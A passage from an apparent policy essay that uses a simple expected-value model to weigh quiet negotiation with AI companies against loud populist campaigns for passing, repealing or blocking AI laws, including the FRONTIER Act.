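| Congress repeals half of the loud route's laws, good and bad | 1 | 2*q* − 0.8 | *q* > 0.90 |

The second and third rows show why it matters so much whether companies are negotiating seriously. If the quiet route had at least a 24 per cent chance of success, the loud route could not do better, even if every law it produced were useful.

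The possibility of repeal strengthens the case for campaigning only if Congress repeals bad laws more often than good ones. A new majority may repeal a law because the other party passed it, as has happened with climate policy in the United States and Australia. In that case, a loud campaign that has divided the parties needs to be right nine times out of ten. The example also assumes that a bad law does no damage before it is repealed, but companies cannot easily undo the effects of some rules, such as an order to close a facility.

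Blocking a bill is simpler. Suppose the group opposes a bill that would do 10 points of harm and would certainly pass without its opposition. With the same odds of success, 10% for the quiet route and 40% for the loud one, the quiet route prevents 1 point of harm on average and the loud route prevents 4. Campaigners need not share reasons for opposing the bill, as the fight over the state-law moratorium showed. If the group is unsure whether the bill would do 10 points of harm or 10 points of good, it should still choose the loud route as long as harm is more likely. The choice is harder for bills like the FRONTIER Act, which safety advocates could reasonably support or try to block.

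The example treats the two routes as separate, but each can affect the other. Leicht wants advocates to use the prospect of a populist backlash to persuade companies to compromise. If that raised the quiet route's chance from 10 to 20 per cent, it would double the route's value without anybody starting a campaign. But companies will take the threat seriously only if they believe somebody could carry it out. Data-centre opponents and the populists in both parties may make it credible enough for now. If those groups lost interest, advocates who had followed Leicht's advice would have no movement of their own to replace them.
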